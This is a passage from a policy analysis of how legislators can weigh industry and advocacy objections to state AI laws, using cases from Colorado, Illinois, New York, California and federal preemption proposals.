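Public institutions had concerns too. The mayors of Denver, Aurora and Colorado Springs spoke against the law, and Vanessa Rutledge of the Independence Institute told Complete Colorado that compliance costs would keep growing for state and local government. The Colorado Hospital Association signed a letter of concern in 2024. The Colorado Association of School Executives supported the replacement in 2026, but the official summary of the hearing doesn't include its reasons.

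### When agreement is evidence

Agreement among parties with different interests can be good evidence because the same false claim rarely benefits all of them. A software company may call a clause unworkable because it would save money if legislators believed the claim. A civil-rights group that wants a stricter law gains nothing from saying the same thing, so if the group agrees, the clause is probably unworkable.

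If a trade group's complaint about a clause has the same likelihood ratio as the earlier example of a firm that calls a rule ruinous, 1.5, it would raise the probability that the clause is defective from 50% to 60%. If a group that wants a stricter law would make the same complaint about 40% of defective clauses and 10% of sound ones, its complaint has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two groups reached their views separately, their complaints together give odds of 6 to 1 that the clause is defective, a probability of about 86%.

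Agreement is much weaker evidence when several parties sign one text. Sixteen organizations signed the *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (May 24, 2024), which the lenders' association AFSA published. They included the hospital association, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. Treating these as sixteen separate complaints, each with a ratio of 1.5, gives odds of about 657 to 1. But if the other fifteen would have signed whatever the drafters wrote, the odds are still 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

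The letter gives little sign that hospitals shaped it. It mentions health care once, in a list of affected sectors, and never mentions patients or doctors. The only power in the bill that it criticizes by name is the attorney general's authority to write rules. The hospital association had also written its own letter to the sponsors on May 4, which is a better source for what hospitals wanted.

The governor's agreement with industry is also hard to count as independent evidence. The three officials made their June 2024 statement after hearing from Colorado businesses. Champoux (2024), in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, then opened the industry's presentation to the task force with that statement and, like the officials, asked to turn the right of appeal into a right to complain to the attorney general. The officials and industry could cite each other for an idea that may have had a single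 source.

People can also agree that a law needs fixing while wanting opposite fixes. Rutledge named Weiser among the people calling for changes, but in 2024 Weiser's office testified that the bill had too few guardrails, according to The Sum & Substance. A legislator should treat critics as agreeing only when they find the same fault in the same clause.

Even agreement among groups with different interests may reflect a bargain. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), the ACLU of Colorado, a disability-rights coalition, the Colorado Technology Association, the hospital association, the school executives and a teachers' union all testified for the bill on May 5, 2026. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and several labor groups wanted it amended, and the summary lists nobody as opposed. This is good evidence that the bill was an acceptable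 compromise, but weaker evidence that the old law had serious faults, because hospitals had won a broad exemption, schools could reuse their existing procedures, and the ACLU had to choose between this bill and a law that nobody was enforcing.

Rodriguez's admission carries more weight because sponsors don't often criticize their own laws. At the signing of the replacement, he called his first law "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). However, he was also promoting the replacement, which he had sponsored.

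### Matching the deletions to the objections

If legislators were only fixing faults in the law, each deletion should correspond to a complaint. The table compares the old law with the new one, using the text in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), and lists what the three industry groups had asked for in December 2024.

| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 | Industry's request |
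|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Output that assists a decision and could alter it | Output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Clearer definition, with wording still under review |
| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | Deleted | Limit it to known risks |
| Risk-management program | Yes | Deleted | Accept recognized standards as compliance |
| Impact assessments | Yearly, and after major changes | Deleted | Require them less often |
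| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Deleted | Deployers need not report themselves |
| Public statement about systems | Yes, normally on the company's website | Deleted | Allow developers to publish it elsewhere |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Yes, unless obvious | Deleted | None |
| Human review of adverse decisions | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable | Replace with complaints to the attorney general |
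| Deployers with under 50 staff | Exempt from the heaviest duties | No exemption | None |
| Time to correct a violation | No guaranteed period | 60 days, until 2030 | 90 days |
| Start date | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 | February 2027 |

Two changes closely match the objections to the original law. Critics said it was too broad, and the new law covers a system only if it affects the outcome, where being capable of affecting it used to be enough. The new law also excludes routine work such as scheduling and customer-service triage. Industry argued that requiring companies to report themselves could be legally problematic, and the new law drops the duty to report discrimination.

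Other deletions went well beyond what the industry groups had requested. Their December 2024 draft would have kept the duty of care, the risk-management program and the assessments in lighter form, though they may have asked for more later. Another possible reason for the deletions is the constitutional objection in xAI's lawsuit, since all three duties were aimed at algorithmic discrimination. But that objection is different from the complaint about paperwork that legislators had heard for two years.

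The hardest deletion to explain is the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The industry groups proposed no change to it, the May 2024 letter doesn't mention it, and complying would have cost little. A free-speech objection to forced disclosure might explain the deletion, but the new law still requires several other disclosures. Legislators also removed legal services from the list of covered decisions. The industry groups had asked them to drop "vague and overly broad terms" from the list, but that phrase doesn't clearly describe legal services.

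Several duties survived the repeal. Deployers must still tell people that a system will help make a decision about them. They have 30 days after an adverse decision to describe it and the system's part in it, though they no longer have to give the principal reasons. People can still correct wrong personal data and ask for human review. The reviewer must now have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and must not simply defer to the system.

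The new law also adds burdens, so it is hard to describe as an industry wish list. It covers personalized prices that put a service out of someone's reach, and it extends protection to some people who live outside Colorado. It voids contract terms that shift liability for discrimination between developer and deployer. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, it removes conditional exemptions for banks and other federally regulated companies, although lenders may combine the new notices with those that federal law already requires. The 2024 letter criticized the attorney general's power to write rules, but legislators made some of those rules mandatory.

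Critics of the old law often mentioned small firms, but those firms gained less from the change than large ones did. An exempt firm with 40 employees already didn't have to do assessments. The change removed its duty of care but required it to keep compliance records for three years.

### Did the rewrite cure the law or gut it?

EPIC complained that SB 26-189 removed "many important safety and testing requirements" and exempted many of the industries most likely to use automated decisions. It also objected that individuals cannot sue under the law. They could not sue under the old law either, and the coalition had asked legislators to change that in 2024.

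The coalition had made a stronger argument about definitions. People rarely know when software has helped reject them. If a company may decide for itself that the law doesn't cover its software, it sends no notice, and nobody outside learns enough to challenge the decision. The coalition pointed to New York City's law on hiring software, which covers only tools that dominate the hiring decision, and cited a study that found employers had almost entirely ignored that law.

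Colorado's new test is broader than New York's, since the software doesn't have to dominate the decision. But deployers must still judge whether their software affected the outcome, and they have a reason to conclude that it didn't. Enforcement will also be limited at first. Legislators gave the attorney general's office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but they will deter little if the office doesn't look for violations.

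The argument for the rewrite is that it replaced vague terms with ones a business can apply. Byte Back (2026) points out that the old law covered decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect", while the new one covers decisions about access, eligibility, selection or pay in a listed field. Companies also remain liable under existing discrimination law, and the new law states that using an automated system is no defense. The 2024 industry letter had argued that such laws already protected people.

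This answers the coalition's worry about a laxer standard better than the old law did, but it doesn't replace the assessments. A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination only after finding some sign of it. The assessments were meant to make companies look for a pattern across all applicants, which no single applicant can see. The rewrite fixed a real fault in the definitions, but it could have done so without removing the main way of finding out whether the systems discriminate.

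### What nobody can find out now

No company ever had to comply with SB 24-205, so forecasts about its effects can't be tested. This applies to the sixteen organizations' warning that it would harm startups and Colorado's economy, and to TechFreedom's warning that companies would lose ground to rivals in other states. Supporters also can't show that the assessments would have uncovered discrimination, or that the attorney general's rules would have clarified the definitions.

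Some related evidence may still appear. Companies that prepared for the June 2026 start date probably paid lawyers and consultants, and a legislator could ask for those invoices, though they would cover only preparation, not compliance. Colorado insurers must still follow a separate state law against unfair discrimination by algorithms and could report what that costs them. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, if they start in December 2027, will test a similar approach in a much larger market.

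Researchers can test forecasts about the replacement law. If the coalition's fear is justified, many deployers will decide the law doesn't cover them. Researchers could check this in late 2027 by finding employers that advertise their use of scoring software and looking for the required notice. The attorney general must also report each January, starting in 2028, how many enforcement actions the office brought and how many companies received time to correct violations. The clause requiring these reports expires on January 1, 2030, so there will be only two unless legislators extend it.

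The Colorado Technology Association supported SB 26-189, and the Colorado Chamber asked for amendments. If either group seeks further cuts in 2027, before any company has experience with the law, legislators can compare the new request with the December 2024 proposals. Repeating an earlier complaint about a clause that legislators left unchanged would be consistent with good faith. The group would need a better explanation for a new complaint about a clause it had already accepted.

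## Does the objector take the same position in other places?

Many objectors lobby in more than one state, so the fourth test compares an objector's positions on the same provision in different places. A legislator picks one duty, such as an annual audit or a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, finds other bills that contain it, and looks up what the objector said about each. An objector who called the duty unworkable in one state and endorsed it in another should be able to explain the difference.

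The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois suit this test. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* found that their definitions, requirements and enforcement are nearly identical, although only Illinois requires annual audits. An objector who treats the three laws differently can't easily attribute the difference to their wording.

### Good reasons for changing position

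Sometimes an objector's position changes because the laws are worded differently. The EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 computing operations, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, while the American frontier laws start at ten times that. A developer whose model falls between the two thresholds could fairly object to the EU's law and raise no objection to California's.

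An objector's position may also change because the evidence has changed. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that developers are still training or testing, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported. The Hugging Face hack a month earlier had fallen outside the law's reporting rules.

A law passed in one place makes a similar law elsewhere cheaper to follow. Suppose a company spends $2 million writing its first safety framework and $100,000 adapting it for each additional state. It could sincerely oppose the first state's bill as too expensive and support a similar bill in the third.

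Finally, companies can change their minds. A sincere change should hold everywhere from then on, while a tactical one is more likely to last only as long as the local fight.

Opposition looks strategic when the objector tells each forum that another one should act. A company might tell a state that only Congress should regulate AI models, tell Congress to rely on voluntary cooperation, and tell European officials to regulate the businesses that use the models. Each argument can be reasonable, but together they leave no forum where the company would accept a binding rule.

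If an objector says Congress should act, the best test is therefore their position on federal bills. Suppose 70% of sincere objectors would support a federal bill with duties like those in the state bill, compared with 20% of those using the argument to avoid any law. Supporting the federal bill would then divide the odds that the objection is strategic by 3.5, and refusing to support it would multiply them by about 2.7. These figures, like the earlier ones, are illustrative.

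### Four companies compared

The Future of Life Institute compared the positions of seven AI companies up to mid-2025. The table uses its findings for four of them and adds later bills. A dash means no position was reported. "Through associations" means a trade group that the company belonged to or had ties with opposed the bill, which is weaker evidence than a letter from the company.

| Provision and place | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
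|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict duties on general-purpose models, EU, 2022–23 | Lobbied against | — | Lobbied against | Lobbied against |
| Code of Practice for those models, EU, 2025 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Safety plans and duty of care, California SB 1047, 2024 | Opposed | Judged that benefits probably exceeded costs | Oppose unless amended | "Concerns" |
| Published safety frameworks, California SB 53, 2025 | No endorsement until signed | Supported | Opposed through associations | Praised after signing |
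| Published safety plans, New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Lobbied governor to follow California | Policy lead criticized the bill | Opposed through associations | Opposed through associations |
| Liability shield, Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Backed the bill, then rejected the shield | Opposed | — | — |
| Annual audits, Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Supported | Supported | Opposed through associations | Opposed through associations |
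| Preemption of state laws, Washington, 2025 | Supported | Opposed | Supported | Supported |
| Duties combined with preemption, Washington, 2026 | Proposed its own version, praised a draft bill | Proposed stronger federal testing | Lobbied for preemption | — |

Google's record resembles the strategic pattern. In Europe its AI lab, DeepMind, lobbied against classing general-purpose models as high-risk, and Google argued that rules should apply to those who turn models into products. In California it warned that state oversight would fragment regulation. In 2025 it asked the federal government to preempt state laws. Shaw (2026) reports in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that Google and other companies lobbying for preemption met a dozen congressional aides on an industry-funded trip to Austin in June 2026.

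A more charitable reading is that these positions are consistent. Someone could hold all of them who believes that each large market should have one set of rules and that the rules should address how AI is used. Google also signed the EU's code after the Act became law. Most of the evidence comes from short summaries by the Future of Life Institute, which summarized OpenAI's 2024 letter inaccurately, so Google's own submissions would be a better basis for judging the company.

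Meta shows that an objector can be consistent but hard to satisfy. It asked the EU to exempt open-source models, told California that SB 1047 would burden open-source developers, and refused to sign the EU's code. Meta stated the same reason in the EU and California, and that reason fits its business of publishing models for others to modify. A legislator can learn from this that changing the clauses on open models matters to Meta, but not whether any version would win its support. The comparison should always cover reasons as well as positions, because a company that opposes every bill also takes a consistent position, even if its reason changes each time.

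### OpenAI from Brussels to Illinois

In 2023 OpenAI lobbied EU officials to weaken parts of the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, which cites reporting by TIME, OpenAI argued that models like GPT-4 should face strict obligations only if someone adapted them for specific uses. OpenAI also pushed to delay transparency requirements and to limit liability for general-purpose models. The strict obligations were those of the Act's high-risk category, a long list of duties designed for products such as hiring software, so OpenAI could sincerely have thought them a poor fit for a general-purpose model.

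A year later, OpenAI told California that the federal government should regulate frontier models. This is compatible with its EU position if OpenAI saw a national-security risk in the models themselves that the EU's category did not address. But OpenAI had now asked EU regulators to focus on uses and California legislators to defer to the federal government, so what it asked of the federal government matters more than either statement.

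In March 2025, in response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, OpenAI supported federal preemption of state AI laws, arguing that inconsistent rules would slow progress. In place of the state laws, it proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government. OpenAI had said that AI rules should come from the federal government, but it did not propose a binding duty on developers like those in the state bills. This response fits the strategic pattern better than anything else in OpenAI's record.

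In August 2025, OpenAI was asking state and federal officials for different things. On August 11, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked California's governor to accept federal or European frameworks as compliance with state law. Ten days later, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. A company can reasonably ask a state for a compatible law while asking Congress for a single national one. But if Congress had barred state laws without imposing any duties of its own, the only binding rules on OpenAI's models would have been the EU's, which OpenAI had lobbied to weaken.

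### The liability shield in Illinois

In February 2026 State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois. As PPC Land describes it, the bill would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be criminal for a person. A developer qualified if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

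OpenAI testified for the bill. A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the wrongdoer's state of mind. The bill would therefore have given AI developers much more protection than operators of other dangerous technologies usually get.

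By mid-May OpenAI had changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* She said OpenAI had been "silent on the provision" and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. Lehane called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

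This explanation is hard to fully accept. The shield was the bill's central provision, and Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI had also tried to limit liability for general-purpose models in Europe. OpenAI lost little by the change, because Cunningham had already said in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief.

Another part of the bill may explain some of OpenAI's support. A developer could have complied with SB 3444 by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by making an agreement with a federal agency, and the bill would have stopped applying once overlapping federal rules existed. OpenAI had asked California for nearly the same two ways to comply the previous August. It may have wanted the bill mainly for these clauses and seen the shield as a bonus. The drafts that OpenAI and Cunningham exchanged, if any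 survive, would show who proposed the shield, and Illinois legislators could still ask for them.

### The passage of SB 315

According to Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, SB 315, the bill that became law, followed two long Senate hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills and private talks that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, had first proposed a broader bill that also covered children's safety. She told Moore that she changed course because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the negotiations, but Moore doesn't say whose red lines they were. Anthropic had supported the broader approach. It still supported a House bill with child-protection duties in May, when both companies endorsed SB 315.

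Legislators then amended SB 315 at the suggestion of the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Among other changes, they moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028, added fees for large developers and clarified that the bill created no civil liability. That clarification means SB 315 gives victims no new right to sue, whereas the shield in SB 3444 would have taken away rights they might already have.

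The House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to Dougherty. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

OpenAI's support for the audits surprised one of its critics. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said he would have expected the company to ask Illinois to copy California and New York "without audits". He described its earlier lobbying as reactive and haphazard but the Illinois effort as a deliberate reset. Calvin had fought OpenAI over both of California's bills, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53, so he had no reason to flatter it.

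OpenAI has also kept its new position on audits outside Illinois. In June 2026 it proposed annual independent audits for a federal law. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed audits, safety frameworks and incident reporting as three core elements that every state should adopt. In September OpenAI endorsed two California bills on independent risk assessments and standards for AI auditors, according to Forkast (2026). If OpenAI had supported audits only to get past an awkward moment in Illinois, it would have had little reason to ask for them in Washington and California too.

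Lehane told Politico that OpenAI turned to the states because California, New York and Illinois were always going to have regulation, and the only question was "what kind". OpenAI could therefore try to get large states to copy one another's laws and so create the national standard it had wanted from Congress. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism". He modeled it on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which many privacy advocates regarded as giveaways to industry.

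On this account, OpenAI has always ranked a federal law first, matching state laws second, and differing state laws last. That ranking can explain why it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, when no other state had such a law, and supported SB 315 in 2026, when two did. It doesn't explain why the company asked the federal government in 2025 to preempt state laws without imposing duties, or why it backed a bill with a liability shield that neither California nor New York had.

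OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 doesn't fit the ranking either. In July, Lehane warned against "policy creep" beyond the shared core of state laws. In August, the company asked California to go beyond that core with a rule on models in training. The request covered only models that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That is almost exactly what had just happened in the Hugging Face hack, which is the obvious reason for the request, though Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought it might also hinder competitors.

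### Anthropic's changes of position

Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny, since it has also changed its position. In 2024 it complained that SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short and asked for 15 days. In 2026 it supported SB 315, which has almost the same provision, with a 72-hour deadline and a 24-hour one for emergencies.

There are two plausible innocent reasons. New York had adopted a 72-hour deadline in December 2025, so Anthropic would have had to prepare for one anyway. The events that trigger the deadline are also narrower than under SB 1047, because Illinois uses nearly the same definitions as SB 53. But Anthropic originally objected that a short deadline would distract people dealing with an incident, and that concern applies equally in Illinois. The company could say whether it asked for a longer deadline there and dropped the request, or no longer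 thinks 72 hours is a problem.

Anthropic's position changed more on what governments may do before any harm occurs. Its main objection to SB 1047 was that the state could sue before then. In June 2026 the company proposed a federal testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Under it, the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail, a much more far-reaching power than suing.

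Anthropic had partly announced this change in advance. In August 2024 it told Newsom that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and it made its proposal 22 months later. Few objectors say when their objection might lapse and then act on it. Another respectable reason for the change is that federal experts may be better qualified than a state attorney general to judge whether a model is dangerous.

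A skeptic could answer that a company can call for federal power to block models with little risk of getting it, since Moore wrote in May that Congress had largely avoided legislating on AI. Anthropic's support for SB 53 and SB 315 counts against this reading, because both bills passed. Its position on a federal bill that includes an emergency power to restrict models would be stronger evidence than its own framework.

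Anthropic has repeatedly said that it would prefer a federal AI law, yet in 2025 it lobbied against federal efforts to override state AI laws. These positions are consistent because the proposals it opposed would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a national standard, but in 2025 they disagreed about whether states should have to stop regulating AI before one existed.

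Anthropic's record on liability is steadier. In 2024 it proposed that developers share liability when a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, and in 2026 it opposed the liability shield in SB 3444. Both positions would expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so they are credible evidence of what it believes, unless it expects to be sued less often than its rivals.

### The patchwork argument

Some companies object that state laws form a burdensome patchwork. The obvious remedy is one national law, so these companies can be judged by what they say when Congress considers one. Two kinds of federal proposal have come up since 2025, and objectors divide quite differently over each.

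The first federal test was a clause in a 2025 House budget bill. It would have barred every state from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years, according to text that the group NAIA quoted to members of Congress. The bill imposed no federal safety duties in exchange. The Senate removed the clause that July. Anthropic lobbied against the clause. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI, Google and Meta supported preemption that year, but not whether each supported this clause.

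Support for such a moratorium is ambiguous evidence of good faith. A company that objects only to inconsistency would be satisfied by one strict rule, fifty identical rules or no rules. A company that also says the federal government should regulate frontier models, as OpenAI did in 2024, ought to find a moratorium unsatisfactory, because it removes state rules without creating federal ones.

In January 2026 a coalition asked Congress to preempt certain state laws temporarily "while a durable national framework is developed", according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Preempting state laws first weakens the pressure for a framework, because companies that dislike regulation then have good reason to let the federal talks drag on. A coalition that means "temporarily" could accept a clause ending the preemption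 on a fixed date if Congress has not passed a framework by then.

A discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026, combined preemption of state laws with duties for AI developers. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). For three years, states could not have regulated the development of AI models, but they could still have regulated their use. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft would simply have preempted California's AB 2013, on training data.

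This is the kind of bill that sincere objectors to a patchwork of state laws say they want. Lehane called the draft a "productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. TechNet, the trade group that had fought Illinois's audits, called it a "constructive starting point". A strategic opponent would probably have been less friendly, but neither Lehane's company nor TechNet committed to supporting the bill. Legislators could ask each of them which clauses would have to change to win its support.

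Safety groups objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". A legislator can use Steinhauser's rule to judge any federal bill by listing the state duties it would displace and looking for a federal equivalent of each. The draft had an equivalent for safety frameworks, but Trahan's office named none for AB 2013.

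On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The federal government could restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A policy manager at Secure AI Now called it the strongest federal frontier bill so far, but not perfect, according to Capitol Releases. TechNet did not endorse the bill, but welcomed it as part of the "continued evolution of the conversation" and looked forward to further talks.

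In June 2026, OpenAI published a federal proposal for annual audits, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and no blanket exemptions from liability. It also proposed that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation be required to evaluate the most capable models before release. With "this comprehensive federal framework in place", OpenAI said, Congress should preempt state laws on the same risks. This is a large improvement on OpenAI's March 2025 request because the duties come before the preemption.

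Khan, who reviewed the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, doubts that the order would hold in practice. Congress can preempt state law in a sentence, but the evaluations depend on measurement methods, qualified assessors and staff that the government doesn't yet have. If preemption took effect when the president signed the bill, SB 53 would lose its force years before the federal system was working. Khan also points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that developers could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, which would be most likely when it was busiest.

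Congress could avoid the gap by preempting each state duty only when its federal equivalent takes effect. It could preempt California's rule on safety frameworks quickly, since developers already publish them, while Illinois's audits would continue until federal auditors were at work. An objector worried about duplicate rules would lose nothing, because no company would face both versions of a duty. If a company still objected, that would suggest it wanted the gap.

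### When a trade group opposes what companies endorse

In Illinois, the trade groups TechNet, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress criticized or opposed the audits that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. If the groups were fighting a bill their own members supported, that would cast doubt on either the groups or the members. Showing this requires evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic belonged to one of the groups at the time.

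Judging by the associations' known members, the split in Illinois may instead have been between companies that wanted the bill and companies that let their associations speak for them. Bloomberg Government lists Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz as members of the Chamber of Progress, and the Future of Life Institute lists Meta as a member of the Computer & Communications Industry Association. TechNet represents Google. It describes itself as a network of chief executives and senior executives, but its statement on the FRONTIER Act names no executive except its own president.

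In the table above, Google and Meta appear as opponents of several bills only through associations. The Future of Life Institute writes that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act "through multiple affiliated groups". One was Tech:NYC, which Meta cofounded. But a trade group can take a position that some members dislike and others never considered, so its opposition is weaker evidence of Meta's views than Meta's own statements on SB 1047.

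The consistency test also applies to associations themselves. In 2025 Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the RAISE Act could conflict with federal policy, although Congress had passed no law on frontier safety. In May 2026 TechNet told Illinois that audits needed national standards first. Two months later there was a federal bill with independent evaluation in its title. If the lack of national standards was TechNet's real objection, it should be willing to say which evaluation rules in that bill it would accept.

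When a trade association opposes a bill, a member company that stays silent benefits from the opposition without having to defend the arguments. A committee chair can remove that advantage by asking each large member in writing whether it agrees with the association's letter. A company that disagrees then has a reason to say so, and one that says it agrees has taken a position that legislators in other states can look up.

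## What does campaign spending add to what the letters say?

Companies and their executives can fight a bill by hiring lobbyists, buying advertisements or paying for a campaign against the legislator who wrote it. Opponents of New York's RAISE Act did all of this while also writing letters, so a reader can compare their conduct with their arguments. The amount they spent roughly shows how much the outcome mattered to them, but it is poor evidence of whether they were right, or even sincere. What the money paid for and whether the opposition eased when the bill changed are better evidence.

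### How the bill changed

Assembly Member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which passed in June 2025 by 119 votes to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, according to the party totals in Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025). Governor Hochul then had the rest of the year to decide whether to sign it. A New York governor can sign a bill in exchange for legislators' agreement to pass "chapter amendments" in the next session, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

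In December, Hochul sent back a version that replaced the whole act with an almost verbatim copy of SB 53, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The sponsors won back some of what they had lost, and Hochul signed the act on December 19. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*, and the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

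The table compares an early draft, the bill as passed, Hochul's proposal and the amended law. The passed text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

| Provision | Early draft | Passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models | Same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same as proposal |
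| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine (first, repeat) | $10 million, $30 million | Same | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |

The New York State Senate's early draft required an annual audit, but legislators, not Hochul, deleted that requirement before the June vote, along with protections for whistleblowers. Bores's office explained that state labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower clause did. Andreessen Horowitz had circulated a memo against the bill before the vote, so lobbying may have contributed to the audit's removal. The advertisements could not have, because they began in late June, after the vote.

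In the December deal, the sponsors lost the release ban, the coverage of developers with large training budgets but little revenue, and most of the duty to report warning signs before anyone is hurt. In return they kept the 72-hour deadline and won a new office, funded by fees on large developers, that can write rules. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they also persuaded Hochul to require developers to describe their safety measures "in detail".

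Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could explain deleting the release ban, which depended on the undefined phrase "unreasonable risk". It doesn't explain cutting the fines by 90% or replacing a precise spending threshold with a revenue threshold. Hochul also said that the law would create a "unified benchmark" with California, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, and this reason explains those changes better.

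### Did the advertisements make the same claims as the letters?

On June 17, 2025, NetChoice asked Hochul to veto the bill. In its *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025), it argued that the bill would add to a patchwork of state laws, punish developers for other people's misuse, rely on ill-defined harms, stifle innovation and compel speech. A week earlier, the AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for open-source developers and academics, had written to legislative leaders. It objected to liability for uses that developers can't control and to the use of computing power as a threshold.

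City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) describes the American Innovators Network as a coalition of young AI companies and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that in 2025 the network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements about the RAISE Act and other New York bills. One contract promised "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. Some of the Facebook advertisements gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor, so a count of letters from the public would have included the network's argument many times.

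The table compares claims in the letters and statements with those in the campaign. Leading the Future, a political group, began advertising against Bores in December.

| Claim | Letters and statements | Campaign | What the passed bill provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchwork | NetChoice: a "harmful patchwork" | Leading the Future: a "chaotic patchwork" | Rules that differed from those California adopted in September |
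| Vague harms | NetChoice: "ill-defined misuses" | American Innovators Network's *Stop the RAISE Act*: "critical harm" is vague | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, by specified means |
| Burden | NetChoice: it would stifle innovation | American Innovators Network's *Protect New York’s Tech Economy*: "every startup will eventually be covered" | Duties only for developers that spent over $100 million training frontier models |
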